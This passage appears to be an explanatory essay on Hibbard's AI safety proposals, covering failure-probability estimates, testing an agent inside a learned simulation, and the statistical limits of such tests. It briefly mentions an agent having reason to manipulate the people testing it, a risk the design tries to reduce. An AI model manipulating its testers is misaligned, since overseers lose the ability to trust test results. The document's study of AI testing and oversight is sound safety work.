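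Hibbard therefore recommends estimating the probability of failure and looking for ways to reduce it, such as his threshold for estimated errors. Guaranteed safe AI also accepts probabilistic guarantees, so the two approaches disagree less than they first appear to. A verified limit is more useful than an estimate if the designers have good reason to believe that their model overestimates the danger, as with the pump, but otherwise the limit is no more reliable than the model.

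Hibbard proposes testing an agent inside a simulation to find failures in advance. The first-stage agent of his two-stage design learns a model of the world, and the agent under test then acts in that model. Its utility function refers only to the simulated world, so it has less reason to manipulate the people running the test. The simulation must finish before anyone looks at it, so the agent and its testers can't converse. The designers then explore the simulated future on a screen and compute statistics such as people's health and wealth. Hibbard doesn't expect accurate forecasts, but the designers would see what kind of future the agent is trying to bring about.

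A test like this could expose a matching error. For example, a designer might notice if the simulated John Smith lies ill while his record lists him as healthy. However, the testing system finds people and objects in the simulation by matching descriptions to the learned model, just as the agent does, so if the model contains only the record, the screen will show a healthy man.

Tests also provide weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, designers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore put the rate below about 0.3%, and putting it below one in a million would take about three million. These bounds apply only to failures inside the simulation, because every run uses the same learned model and contains the same errors.

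Hibbard says his own design is also likely to contain errors, because it is complex and has eight parts that have to work together.
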